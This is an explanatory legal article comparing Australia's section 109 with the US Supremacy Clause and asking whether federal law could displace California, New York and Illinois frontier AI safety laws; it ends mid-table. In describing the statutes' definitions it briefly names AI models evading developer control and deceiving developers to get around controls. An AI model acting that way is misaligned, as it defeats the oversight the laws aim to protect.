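# Section 109 of the Australian Constitution and the federal preemption of state AI laws

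## What do the two constitutions say, and which AI laws are in dispute?

Section 109 of the Australian Constitution applies when a law of one of the six states is inconsistent with a Commonwealth (national) law. The Commonwealth law prevails, and the state law has no effect to the extent that the two conflict. The Supremacy Clause of the United States Constitution is an older rule of the same kind, and Americans call the displacement of state law under it preemption.

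California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for the developers of the most powerful AI models. Congress has not, but a bill in the House of Representatives would regulate the same developers nationally and displace some of what the states have done. Australian judges have spent more than a century working out when a national law overrides a state law, and some of their answers may help with the current American dispute, though others may not apply.

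### Why a federation needs a priority rule

The Australian Constitution lists the powers of the Commonwealth Parliament, mostly in section 51. A few belong to the Commonwealth alone, and the Australian Parliamentary Library's *The Commonwealth Parliament's place in Australia's federal structure* gives customs duties and defence as examples. The states have no such list and kept broad powers when they joined the federation in 1901, so they can legislate on many of the same subjects as the Commonwealth. Lawyers call these shared powers concurrent. Workplace law is the standard example. Until 2009, the Commonwealth and the states ran separate but overlapping systems of industrial relations, according to the Parliamentary Education Office's *What is a concurrent power and what is an example of one?*

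A country could avoid conflicts between federal and state laws by giving each level of government its own exclusive areas of authority, the first strategy listed in the Heritage Foundation's *Supremacy Clause*. The United States came fairly close to this for a while. *Article VI Supreme Law* (2022), from the Constitution Annotated, an official commentary on the US Constitution, describes how the Supreme Court kept federal and state authority largely separate in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, so the two seldom conflicted. In the 1930s and 1940s the Court abandoned that approach and let both levels regulate much more of the same activity. Congress may therefore regulate an AI developer because it trades across the whole country, and the states where it operates may regulate it for the safety of their residents.

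When national and state governments can legislate on the same subjects, the system works badly without a rule for which law prevails. The Articles of Confederation, which governed the United States from 1781 to 1789, did not make national law superior to state law. The 1783 peace treaty with Britain promised that nobody would impede the recovery of pre-war debts, yet some states had laws that impaired British creditors' rights, and it was unclear whether state courts had to follow the treaty. James Madison complained that national law was merely "recommendatory". The delegates who met in 1787 to fix this considered the Virginia Plan, which would have let Congress veto state laws and use military force against states that disobeyed federal law. They instead adopted a clause for judges to apply.

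### The two clauses

The Supremacy Clause, the second clause of Article VI of the US Constitution, makes the Constitution, federal laws made "in Pursuance thereof", and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land". Judges in every state are bound by them, even if their own state's constitution or laws are "to the Contrary". A valid federal law therefore outranks any state law. Judges must still decide when a state law is "to the Contrary" of a federal one, and whether Congress had the power to make the federal law.

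The Australian clause, section 109, is shorter. It provides that when a state law "is inconsistent with a law of the Commonwealth, the latter shall prevail", and the state law "shall, to the extent of the inconsistency, be invalid" (AustLII, *Commonwealth of Australia Constitution Act*). Only the inconsistent part of the state law is therefore invalid. Section 109 does not define "inconsistent", so judges must decide what it means.

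Each country therefore relies heavily on one vague expression. The Victorian Government Solicitor's Office's *Navigating conflicting State and Commonwealth laws* (2020), a guide by lawyers who advise an Australian state, says that section 109 resolves conflicts "at least in theory", but that in practice it has led to long judicial arguments on subjects ranging from IVF to hot air balloons. According to the Constitution Annotated, litigants in the United States rarely argue about what the Supremacy Clause means, and instead argue about what the words of the federal statute cover and what Congress was trying to do. The same is largely true in Australia, where the guide tells lawyers to work out the scope of both laws by ordinary statutory interpretation before looking for any conflict.

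Nobody can therefore tell from the constitutional text alone whether a California AI safety law would survive a national one. It depends on the details of the two statutes, so the state statutes need to be described carefully.

### The three state laws

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

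New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers. She signed the amending law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the original article and substitutes a new one, much of it word for word the same as SB 53. Commentary on the RAISE Act from 2025 therefore describes a text that never came into force.

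Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Before the signing, he explained the motive, saying that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported.

The definitions are nearly identical across the three statutes. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

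The statutes all target "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

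The table lists the main duties. They come from *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws; the New York text above; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with two duties delayed to 2028 |
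| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, from January 1, 2028 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Report where death or serious injury is imminent | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly for large developers, from January 1, 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
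| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three laws center on a safety framework, a document in which a large developer must describe how it handles ten listed matters. These include how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must publish the framework, review it every year, and comply with it. The states do not set the safety thresholds, and no state official has to approve a model before release. Failing to follow the framework is itself a violation, so a company's own published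 promises become enforceable. New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each matter, while California and Illinois require a description of how it "approaches" them.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models in-house.

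The incident deadlines differ in both length and starting point. A "critical safety incident" covers four things: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's 72 hours start when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Under the New York text, the clock starts either then or when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company could therefore have to report to New York and Illinois based on a reasonable belief, days before it had any duty to report to California.

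Only Illinois has the audit duty. Each year a large developer must hire an outside auditor to check its compliance with the framework and transparency rules, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists January 1, 2028, as the start date for both the audit and framework duties, as does the statute. The requirements for transparency and incident reports have no later start date, so they take effect with the Act in January 2027.

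California and Illinois have nearly the same whistleblower rules but enforce them differently. In both states, a developer may not punish or gag an employee responsible for safety risks who reports a serious danger, or a breach of the state's Act, to the authorities or to a superior. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. A California employee can sue, and once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. The Illinois Act creates no private right to sue, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out, but it extends the state's general Whistleblower Act to cover employees who report violations in good faith.

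From January 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York or Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement on file, naming its owners and contacts, and has paid its share of the cost of running the scheme. The penalty is $1,000 a day. California has no equivalent requirement. The filing requirement is the closest any of the three statutes comes to a license, although neither state has a stated power to refuse a complete filing on the ground that the model is unsafe.

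Only the attorney general of each state can seek the large fines, and only against large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they do not face the million-dollar penalties. In practice, the dispute over national law therefore concerns a handful of rich companies. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three statutes similar enough that they already amount to a de facto national compliance standard for those companies, which operate in all three states.

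The drafters of these laws expected Congress to act at some point. SB 53 provides that it "shall not apply to the extent that it is preempted by federal law" and that it gives way where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The New York and Illinois laws have no preemption clause, but they hardly need one, since the Supremacy Clause would have the same effect.

All three laws also provide a way for federal compliance to count as state compliance. In California and New York, officials may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state one, though New York still requires copies of the reports. Illinois officials can accept federal compliance for the whole Act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits as demanding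 as the Illinois ones. The states offer these arrangements voluntarily. A federal statute could require them to accept federal compliance, and their views on equivalence would then matter much less.

### The federal position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted no statute on frontier AI, but its members have proposed two approaches. The first would have blocked state laws without putting much in their place. A 2025 budget package included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that July. The second combines national duties with a narrower limit on the states. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of this kind, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the three state laws and finds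 that it borrows most of their structure but would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models.

The pending bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House in July 2026. It would also regulate frontier developers nationally and displace some state laws. A new Congress convenes in January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses and must be reintroduced. The New York and Illinois statutes take effect in about the same week, so the state laws will probably be in force in all three states before Congress votes on anything that could displace them.

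The June draft set a 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, as California does, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. If Congress enacted that deadline without mentioning the states' deadlines, a developer that reported to both Illinois and Washington within 72 hours would obey both laws, so perhaps there is no conflict. But a judge might think that Congress chose 15 days to give companies time to find out what had happened, and that a 72-hour rule defeats that purpose. Or the judge might read the federal statute as the complete law for frontier developers, in which case even a state deadline of exactly 15 days would be invalid. Australian and American courts have a test for each of these readings, but the two countries' tests do not match exactly. Which of these tests would decide whether a national law voids the statutes of California, New York and Illinois, and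 how much of each statute would be left?

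## Can state AI laws be displaced without a national law that regulates AI?

The federal government has tried two ways to displace state AI laws without regulating AI itself. One is for the president to act alone, through orders, lawsuits and federal agencies. By mid-November 2026, this had produced no ruling against its main target, a Colorado law. The other is for Congress to forbid the states to regulate AI without adding any federal rules. A proposal to do this passed the House of Representatives in 2025 but failed in the Senate.

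### What the president ordered

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, days after congressional leaders gave up on attaching a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, criticizes "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and makes a "minimally burdensome" national framework the policy of the United States. It directs federal agencies to oppose state regulation until Congress enacts such a framework.

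The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that are "inconsistent with the policy". She did so on January 9, 2026, in a one-page memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The memo lists the grounds its lawyers may use: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful in some other way. (The department set up another AI task force in November 2026, which Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, describes as a coordinator of criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.)

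The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a review of state AI laws that identified the "onerous" ones. At a minimum, it had to list laws that make AI models alter their "truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The second category could cover the state frontier laws, because they consist largely of duties to publish and report. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that Commerce had neither finished nor announced the review. The delay also holds up the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, whose deadline under the order starts running only when Commerce publishes its list. The FCC is then supposed to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.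 This step is the part of the order closest in subject to the California, New York and Illinois statutes.

The order also directed Commerce to issue a notice declaring states with onerous AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The law firm Proskauer noted, after the March deadline had passed, that Commerce had not published that notice either. Losing a grant might persuade a legislature to repeal its AI law, but the law stays in force until the legislature repeals it.

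### Why a policy does not preempt

The order's test for a bad state law is a little like section 109, since both use the word "inconsistent". But the order compares state laws with a presidential policy, while section 109 compares them with national laws. The Supremacy Clause does not put presidential policy above state law.

Presidents can sometimes make orders with the force of law, but the authority must come from Congress or the Constitution. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because neither had authorized it. An executive order that has such authority can override state law. The Court accepted this in *Old Dominion Branch v Austin* (1974), a case about an order on labor relations within the federal workforce, which the president manages. Nobody has identified a similar source of presidential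 authority over a private AI developer's dealings with California.

Executive Order 14365 does not claim to displace state AI laws by itself. Its first section says the administration "must act with the Congress" to get a national standard, and its last says the order creates no right that a person could enforce in court against the United States. If California's attorney general sues a developer for breaking SB 53, the developer cannot plead the order as a defense. The order has not stopped states from legislating. In June 2026, six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly passing AI laws, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July.

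Agency regulations are a more serious threat to state law. A federal banking regulator issued a rule that let savings banks demand full repayment of a mortgage when the borrower sold the house, a practice that California law restricted. In *Fidelity Federal Savings and Loan v de la Cuesta* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that the rule displaced California's restriction, writing that "Federal regulations have no less pre-emptive effect than federal statutes". A valid federal regulation on incident reports could therefore displace New York's 72-hour deadline.

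A federal agency's regulation can displace state law only if it is valid, which means that Congress gave the agency the power to make it. The Supreme Court applied this limit to the FCC in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v FCC* (1986), when the agency tried to override state rules on how phone companies depreciate their equipment. Since *Loper Bright v Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute empowers an agency to do, instead of deferring to the agency's reasonable reading. Congress created the FCC to regulate communication by wire and radio, and training a large model in a data center does not fit well within that role. When the FCC asked about state laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI", state attorneys general argued in comments published by the California Attorney General that preempting such laws would go far beyond the agency's authority.

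The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, has more obvious jurisdiction, because the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices in almost every industry. In July, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement that used Colorado as its example. Its theory is roughly that consumers expect accurate answers from an AI system, so a company that secretly steers the answers toward some other goal deceives them. A state law that requires such steering would then require what federal law forbids, and so be "impliedly preempted".

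The theory's weakness is that the deception lies in the secrecy. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes the target as distortion toward "undisclosed objectives". If that is right, a company could adjust its model as the state requires, tell its users, and obey both laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group, also argues that the proposal would make the FTC an arbiter of accuracy, in breach of the First Amendment, and that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced.

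Even a final statement would have limited force. The law firm Steptoe points out that the FTC framed the document as guidance rather than a rule, and a regulator's opinion about preemption does not bind a court. In *Wyeth v Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's claim, in the preamble to a regulation, that its approval of a drug's label preempted state lawsuits over the label. The Court let a patient keep the damages a Vermont jury had awarded her.

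In any case, the FTC's theory hardly touches the state frontier laws, which do not tell a developer what its model should answer.

### The case against Colorado

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general on April 9, 2026, over SB 24-205, a statute that required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* sets out the claims, which rested on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. xAI objected in particular that the law exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

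The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. Its complaint argued that Colorado was pressuring companies to calibrate their systems by demographic group, which would violate the Equal Protection Clause. The administration did not argue preemption in this case, although it had set up a task force that could do so.

The explanation is partly procedural. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an unconditional right to join an equal-protection case that the Attorney General certifies as being of general public importance, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico let the government in on that basis the same day. The government probably also had little basis for arguing preemption, since no federal statute regulated AI discrimination in a way that Colorado's law could contradict, and the FTC had not yet published its theory. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *DOJ Joins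 xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, suggested that the government might be turning to litigation because its attempts to preempt by legislation had failed.

No judge has ruled on any of the claims yet. On April 27 a magistrate judge granted a joint request to pause the case. xAI has not yet filed a motion for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order, and must do so within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules implementing the law. Colorado may not start enforcing the law until 14 days after the court decides that motion. Jenner & Block describes the agreement as one not to enforce the law against xAI, but the order's wording is not limited to xAI.

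Colorado's legislature then repealed SB 24-205 on May 14 and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The April order already covered any replacement passed in the same session. The state scheduled a hearing on its draft rules for October 26, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). In mid-November, the court's docket showed no injunction motion.

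A lawsuit has therefore kept a state AI law on hold for more than six months, with the state's agreement and without anyone proving the law invalid. This would be hard to repeat against SB 53 or the RAISE Act on the same legal ground, because those statutes do not address race, sex or discriminatory outcomes.

xAI tried again in July, this time against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images of people. It relied on the First Amendment, and on September 4 a federal judge refused an injunction, mostly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed before suing. xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A First Amendment case against the frontier laws would have more to work with. In *X Corp v Bonta* (2024) a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate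 categories such as hate speech. A developer could say that a compulsory safety framework is similar. California would answer that a company's account of how it secures its model weights is much more factual than its opinion of what counts as hate speech.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

The task force's memo lists interstate commerce first among its grounds. People often confuse this argument with preemption because both can lead a judge to strike down a state law to protect a national market.

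The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Judges have long read into that power an unwritten limit on state laws, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Unlike preemption, this limit applies even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Congress can lift it by passing a statute that permits state laws the judges would otherwise have struck down.

The clause mainly forbids protectionism. Courts nearly always strike down laws that favor a state's own businesses over outsiders. If a law treats everyone alike, courts apply the more lenient test from *Pike v Bruce Church* (1970) and uphold it unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. Some older cases also seemed to forbid a state from controlling business outside its borders, which is the basis for the executive order's complaint that state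 laws "sometimes impermissibly regulate beyond State borders".

*National Pork Producers Council v Ross* (2023) greatly weakened that idea. California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in pens too small to turn around in. California imports nearly all its pork, so farmers in places like Iowa would bear most of the cost. The producers admitted that the law treated California farmers the same way, but argued that it was invalid because in practice it dictated how people in other states raised pigs. All nine justices rejected the producers' proposed rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that many ordinary state laws, including tax and environmental laws, affect behavior elsewhere.

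The producers also lost under the *Pike* test, by five votes to four, but the five did not agree on why. Some thought that judges cannot weigh dollars against animal welfare, and some thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden. Six justices still wanted to keep the balancing test for at least some laws that do not discriminate.

Challengers to the frontier laws therefore face a difficult case. Each of the three statutes applies the same rules to developers wherever they are headquartered, and several of the biggest are in California, so SB 53 can hardly be a scheme to protect Californians from outside competition. Under *Pike*, a developer would point to the burden of reporting to three governments on different timetables, and the states would point to the risk of mass deaths. Davis Wright Tremaine's view that the three laws already work as a de facto national standard would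 help the states, since a common standard is less of a burden than three conflicting ones.

One argument against the state laws remains. The pork law regulated sales inside California, while the frontier laws also cover how a company assesses and uses its models internally. If a developer trained a model in Texas for use only by its own staff there, and California demanded a risk summary, a court might see that as direct regulation of out-of-state conduct, which *Ross* did not approve. New York and Illinois are partly protected because their filing requirement applies to developing, deploying or operating a model in the state.

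Section 92 of the Australian Constitution requires trade among the states to be "absolutely free". Since *Cole v Whitfield* (1988), the High Court, the country's highest court, has read it mainly as a ban on protectionist discrimination. Like the dormant Commerce Clause in the United States, section 92 can invalidate a state law even when no Commonwealth statute covers the subject, so it operates separately from section 109.

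### A ban with nothing behind it

Congress has the power to make law, so its attempt to displace state AI laws without regulating AI looks stronger. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, by 215 votes to 214, which provided that "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. Its exceptions included laws that apply to everyone in the same way and laws that make AI easier to deploy. The bill put no safety duties on AI companies to replace the state laws it would have blocked.

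Senate rules let a budget bill pass with a simple majority but limit it to budget matters, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the House's ban as a condition on broadband money. A state could have turned down the money and kept its laws. An attempted compromise with a five-year term collapsed, and on July 1, 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to strip the condition from the bill, so no court had to decide whether the House's unconditional ban was constitutional.

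*Murphy v National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) tests whether Congress can displace state law without regulating the activity itself. A 1992 federal statute made it unlawful for most states to "authorize by law" betting on sports, but did not make sports betting itself a federal crime. New Jersey repealed parts of its own prohibition so that casinos and racetracks could take bets, and the college and professional sports leagues sued.

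New Jersey won under the anticommandeering rule, which the Court had applied in the 1990s to hold that Congress cannot order a state legislature to pass a law or state officials to run a federal program. The leagues argued that the 1992 statute was different because it only told states what they could not do. Justice Samuel Alito called that distinction "empty", because in both cases Congress was giving orders to a legislature. One reason for the rule is that voters should know whom to blame for a law. If New Jersey has to keep a ban that its voters dislike, they will blame state legislators for a choice Congress made.

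The leagues also argued that the statute was ordinary preemption. Alito answered that a preempting law must rest on a power that the Constitution gives to Congress, and must be "best read as one that regulates private actors". The betting statute failed the second condition because it put no duty on private people and gave them no right to do anything.

On its face, the moratorium has the same defect. Its subject is "no State" and its verb is "may enforce", so it restricts states and requires nothing of developers.

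But *Murphy* also contains the best reply. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it barred states from making or enforcing laws on fares, routes and services. That provision is also addressed to states, but Alito said that what matters is its effect, which is to give airlines "a federal right to engage in certain conduct" subject only to federal constraints. A defender of the moratorium can argue that it would likewise give developers a federal right to build and sell models free from AI-specific state rules, and that the ban on enforcement is just how Congress worded that right.

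This argument has some force, because the betting statute stopped states from lifting restrictions and gave no gambler or casino any freedom, whereas the moratorium would have stopped states from imposing restrictions and so left private companies freer. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily barred states from taxing internet access, is a precedent of sorts. Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016, without replacing the state taxes with a federal one.

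The objection to this reply is that almost any order to a state not to regulate something makes somebody freer. If that is enough to meet the requirement that a federal law regulate private actors, the requirement rules out very little. Airlines also remained under federal safety regulation when the states had to withdraw, and they still needed federal permission to fly. An AI developer under the moratorium would have been subject to general federal law but to no federal AI law. The dispute depends on whether the phrase "subject only to certain (federal) constraints" requires some real constraints or can be satisfied by nearly none, which *Murphy* does not settle.

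The defenders probably have the stronger argument on SB 53, because the statute regulates private companies and it is easy to describe their right to be free of it. Their argument is harder to make for state laws on a state's own use of AI. If a legislature tells its police when they may rely on facial recognition, a federal ban on enforcing that rule gives no obvious right to a private person. It looks much more like an order from Congress about how a state should run itself.

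A bill that regulates developers directly avoids most of this argument. The June 2026 House draft paired its three-year bar on state laws with a duty on large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The FRONTIER Act takes the same approach. When a statute also imposes federal duties on private companies, a court can easily read its bar on state laws as part of regulating those companies.

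### What Australia requires

The text of section 109 sets a similar threshold. A state law gives way only when it is inconsistent with "a law of the Commonwealth", so the first step is to identify one.

The Commonwealth laws that can override state law under section 109 include both Acts of Parliament and regulations that the government validly makes under them. In *Commonwealth of Australia v State of Western Australia* (1999), Western Australia's Mining Act applied, or might have applied, to land that the Commonwealth owned or leased. The High Court of Australia had to consider whether the Mining Act was inconsistent with a Commonwealth statute on land acquisition and, separately, with the Defence Force Regulations.

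Industrial awards are a less obvious example. For most of the twentieth century, a Commonwealth tribunal settled labor disputes by making awards that fixed wages and conditions for an industry. An award was not strictly a law, but an Act of Parliament made it binding. In *Ex parte McLean* (1930), Justice Owen Dixon explained that a state law that contradicts an award is therefore inconsistent with that Act.

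Under that test, an Australian copy of Executive Order 14365 would not displace a state law. A prime minister can announce a policy of minimal AI regulation, but without a statute there would be nothing for the state law to conflict with. Regulations could displace a state law if Parliament had passed an Act allowing the government to make them. American and Australian law agree almost completely on this point.

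If the Commonwealth Parliament passed a statute saying only that the states may not regulate AI, its validity would be doubtful. Section 109 gives priority only to valid Commonwealth laws, and a valid law must be about a subject listed in the Constitution. A law about corporations or telecommunications qualifies, but the powers of state parliaments are not a listed subject. An Australian judge would therefore first ask what the statute is about, whereas an American judge would ask whether Congress had commandeered the states.

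The Native Title Act Case (1995) was a famous dispute over a Commonwealth law that restricted what states could do. In *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992), the High Court had recognized that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people could still hold rights in their traditional land. The Commonwealth responded with the Native Title Act 1993. *High Court Challenge*, an educational resource from Australia's National Film and Sound Archive, says the Act was intended as a minimum standard and a model for the states. Western Australia passed its own statute opposing the Commonwealth's approach and sued to have the Commonwealth Act struck down, while Indigenous groups challenged the state's statute in court. Western Australia argued, among other things, that the Commonwealth Act discriminated against it and impaired its ability to legislate and govern.

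On March 16, 1995, the High Court upheld the Commonwealth's Native Title Act and struck down Western Australia's Act (Pritchard 1995). The Commonwealth Act prohibits anyone from extinguishing native title contrary to its terms, which is a serious restriction on state parliaments that could otherwise have done so. But the restriction protects the people who hold the title, and the Act also sets up a process through which they can claim it. Its survival therefore does not show that a statute would survive if it only declared that the states had lost their power over land, and gave no one any rights or duties.

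*Bayside City Council v Telstra* (2004) involved something closer to an AI moratorium. A Commonwealth telecommunications statute provides that a state law "has no effect" to the extent that it discriminates against telecom carriers. Local councils in New South Wales and Victoria had used state laws to charge the carriers for their cables. The High Court upheld the Commonwealth provision, and the councils lost their charges. Like the 2025 moratorium, the provision is aimed at state laws, but it protects identifiable private companies in an industry that the Commonwealth may regulate. An Australian parliament that wanted to free AI developers from state rules would do well to give them an express immunity in the same way and tie it to a subject on the Commonwealth's list of legislative powers.

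## When does a state law directly conflict with a Commonwealth law?

An express immunity like the one in *Bayside* makes a judge's job easier, because Parliament has already described the state laws that must give way. Many Commonwealth statutes have no such clause. The judge then has to put the two laws side by side and work out whether they clash in what they do. Australian lawyers call a clash of this kind direct inconsistency, and it has two forms. Sometimes nobody can obey both laws. More often people could obey both, but the state law would get in the way of the Commonwealth one. (Judges have a separate test, covering the field, for a Commonwealth law that Parliament meant to be the only law on its subject.)

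### When nobody can obey both laws

Queensland's Liquor Act let the voters of a district vote to reduce the number of liquor licenses there. The Act required the first such vote to take place at the Senate election of 1917, if there was one before September 30. In 1917 the Commonwealth Parliament passed an electoral law that barred any "referendum or vote of the electors of any State" on a federal polling day. Queensland still held its liquor vote on the day of the Senate election, May 5, 1917, and the voters of Toowong, in Brisbane, voted to cut their licenses by a quarter.

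The state's Licensing Court then chose the Regatta Hotel as one of the places that would lose its license. The hotel's owner, Sarah Ann Daniell, challenged the decision, and the High Court of Australia heard the case as *The King v The Licensing Court of Brisbane; Ex parte Daniell* (1920). Six of the seven judges reasoned that because Queensland law required a vote on May 5 and Commonwealth law prohibited it, section 109 removed Queensland's authority to hold it. Without that authority, the vote could not support the Licensing Court's decision or anything else that depended on it, and Daniell won.

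Queensland's lawyers argued that the Commonwealth statute punished whoever held the poll but did not invalidate its result. Six judges answered by citing English cases in which a contract that Parliament had forbidden gave nobody any rights. The seventh judge, Henry Higgins, doubted this and thought the poll was valid. Katz, in *Ex parte Daniell and the Operation of Inoperative Laws*, found neither side convincing. Katz points out that voiding a contract further penalises the person who broke the law, whereas voiding a poll penalises voters who did nothing wrong. So even when two laws seem to contradict each other flatly, as these did, the judges had to interpret the federal ban before they could decide its effect on the state law.

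The Victorian Government Solicitor's Office uses a clearer example, the Federal Court case *McBain v Victoria* (2000). Victoria allowed IVF treatment only for women who were married or in a de facto relationship. The Commonwealth's Sex Discrimination Act 1984 made it unlawful to refuse a service because of someone's marital status. A doctor asked to provide IVF to a single woman would break the Victorian law by treating her and the Commonwealth law by refusing.

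Contradictions like these are uncommon in business regulation. Most regulations set a limit or a deadline, and a company can usually satisfy two of them by keeping to the stricter one. If being able to obey both laws always ruled out inconsistency, section 109 would seldom help a regulated company. For a long time the High Court seemed to use that test, as Justice Herbert Evatt recalled in 1937, but it had stopped treating it as decisive by the time of *Clyde Engineering v Cowburn* (1926), a case about working hours.

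### Alter, impair or detract

Justice Dixon gave the wider test its standard wording in *The State of Victoria v The Commonwealth of Australia* (1937), a High Court of Australia case about a shipwreck. Lawyers call the case the *Kakariki*.

On January 29, 1937, the steamship Kakariki collided with another steamship in Port Phillip, the bay at Melbourne, and sank in waters that other ships used. Under Victoria's Marine Act, a port officer could get a warrant to remove a wreck and make the owner pay. Under the Commonwealth's Navigation Act, a federal minister could order the owner to remove a wreck, or remove it and recover the cost. The minister had done nothing, and Victoria was ready to act, but its lawyers feared that the owner would refuse to pay, arguing that the Commonwealth power had invalidated the state one.

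In the best-known statement of when a state law fails, Dixon wrote that it is invalid to the extent that it would "alter, impair or detract from the operation of" a Commonwealth law. He found that Victoria's law did none of those things. The Commonwealth power existed to keep shipping routes clear, and a second authority able to clear them helped with that. If the minister had begun to remove the wreck, the port officer would probably have had to stand aside, but only from then on and only for that wreck. All the judges agreed that Victoria could go ahead.

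The *Kakariki* concerned powers that officials might never use. A state law is much more likely to fail Dixon's test when both it and the Commonwealth law fix what one person owes another, as in the High Court of Australia's *Telstra Corporation Limited v Worthing* (1999). Worthing, a telephone linesman, claimed compensation for three back injuries. The first two raised a separate point, because his employer was then a government commission with a statutory immunity. By the third, in June 1993, he worked for the phone company Telstra. A Commonwealth compensation Act covered Telstra's workers, but he claimed under the New South Wales Act, which was more generous in several ways.

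| | New South Wales Act | Commonwealth Act |
|---|---|---|
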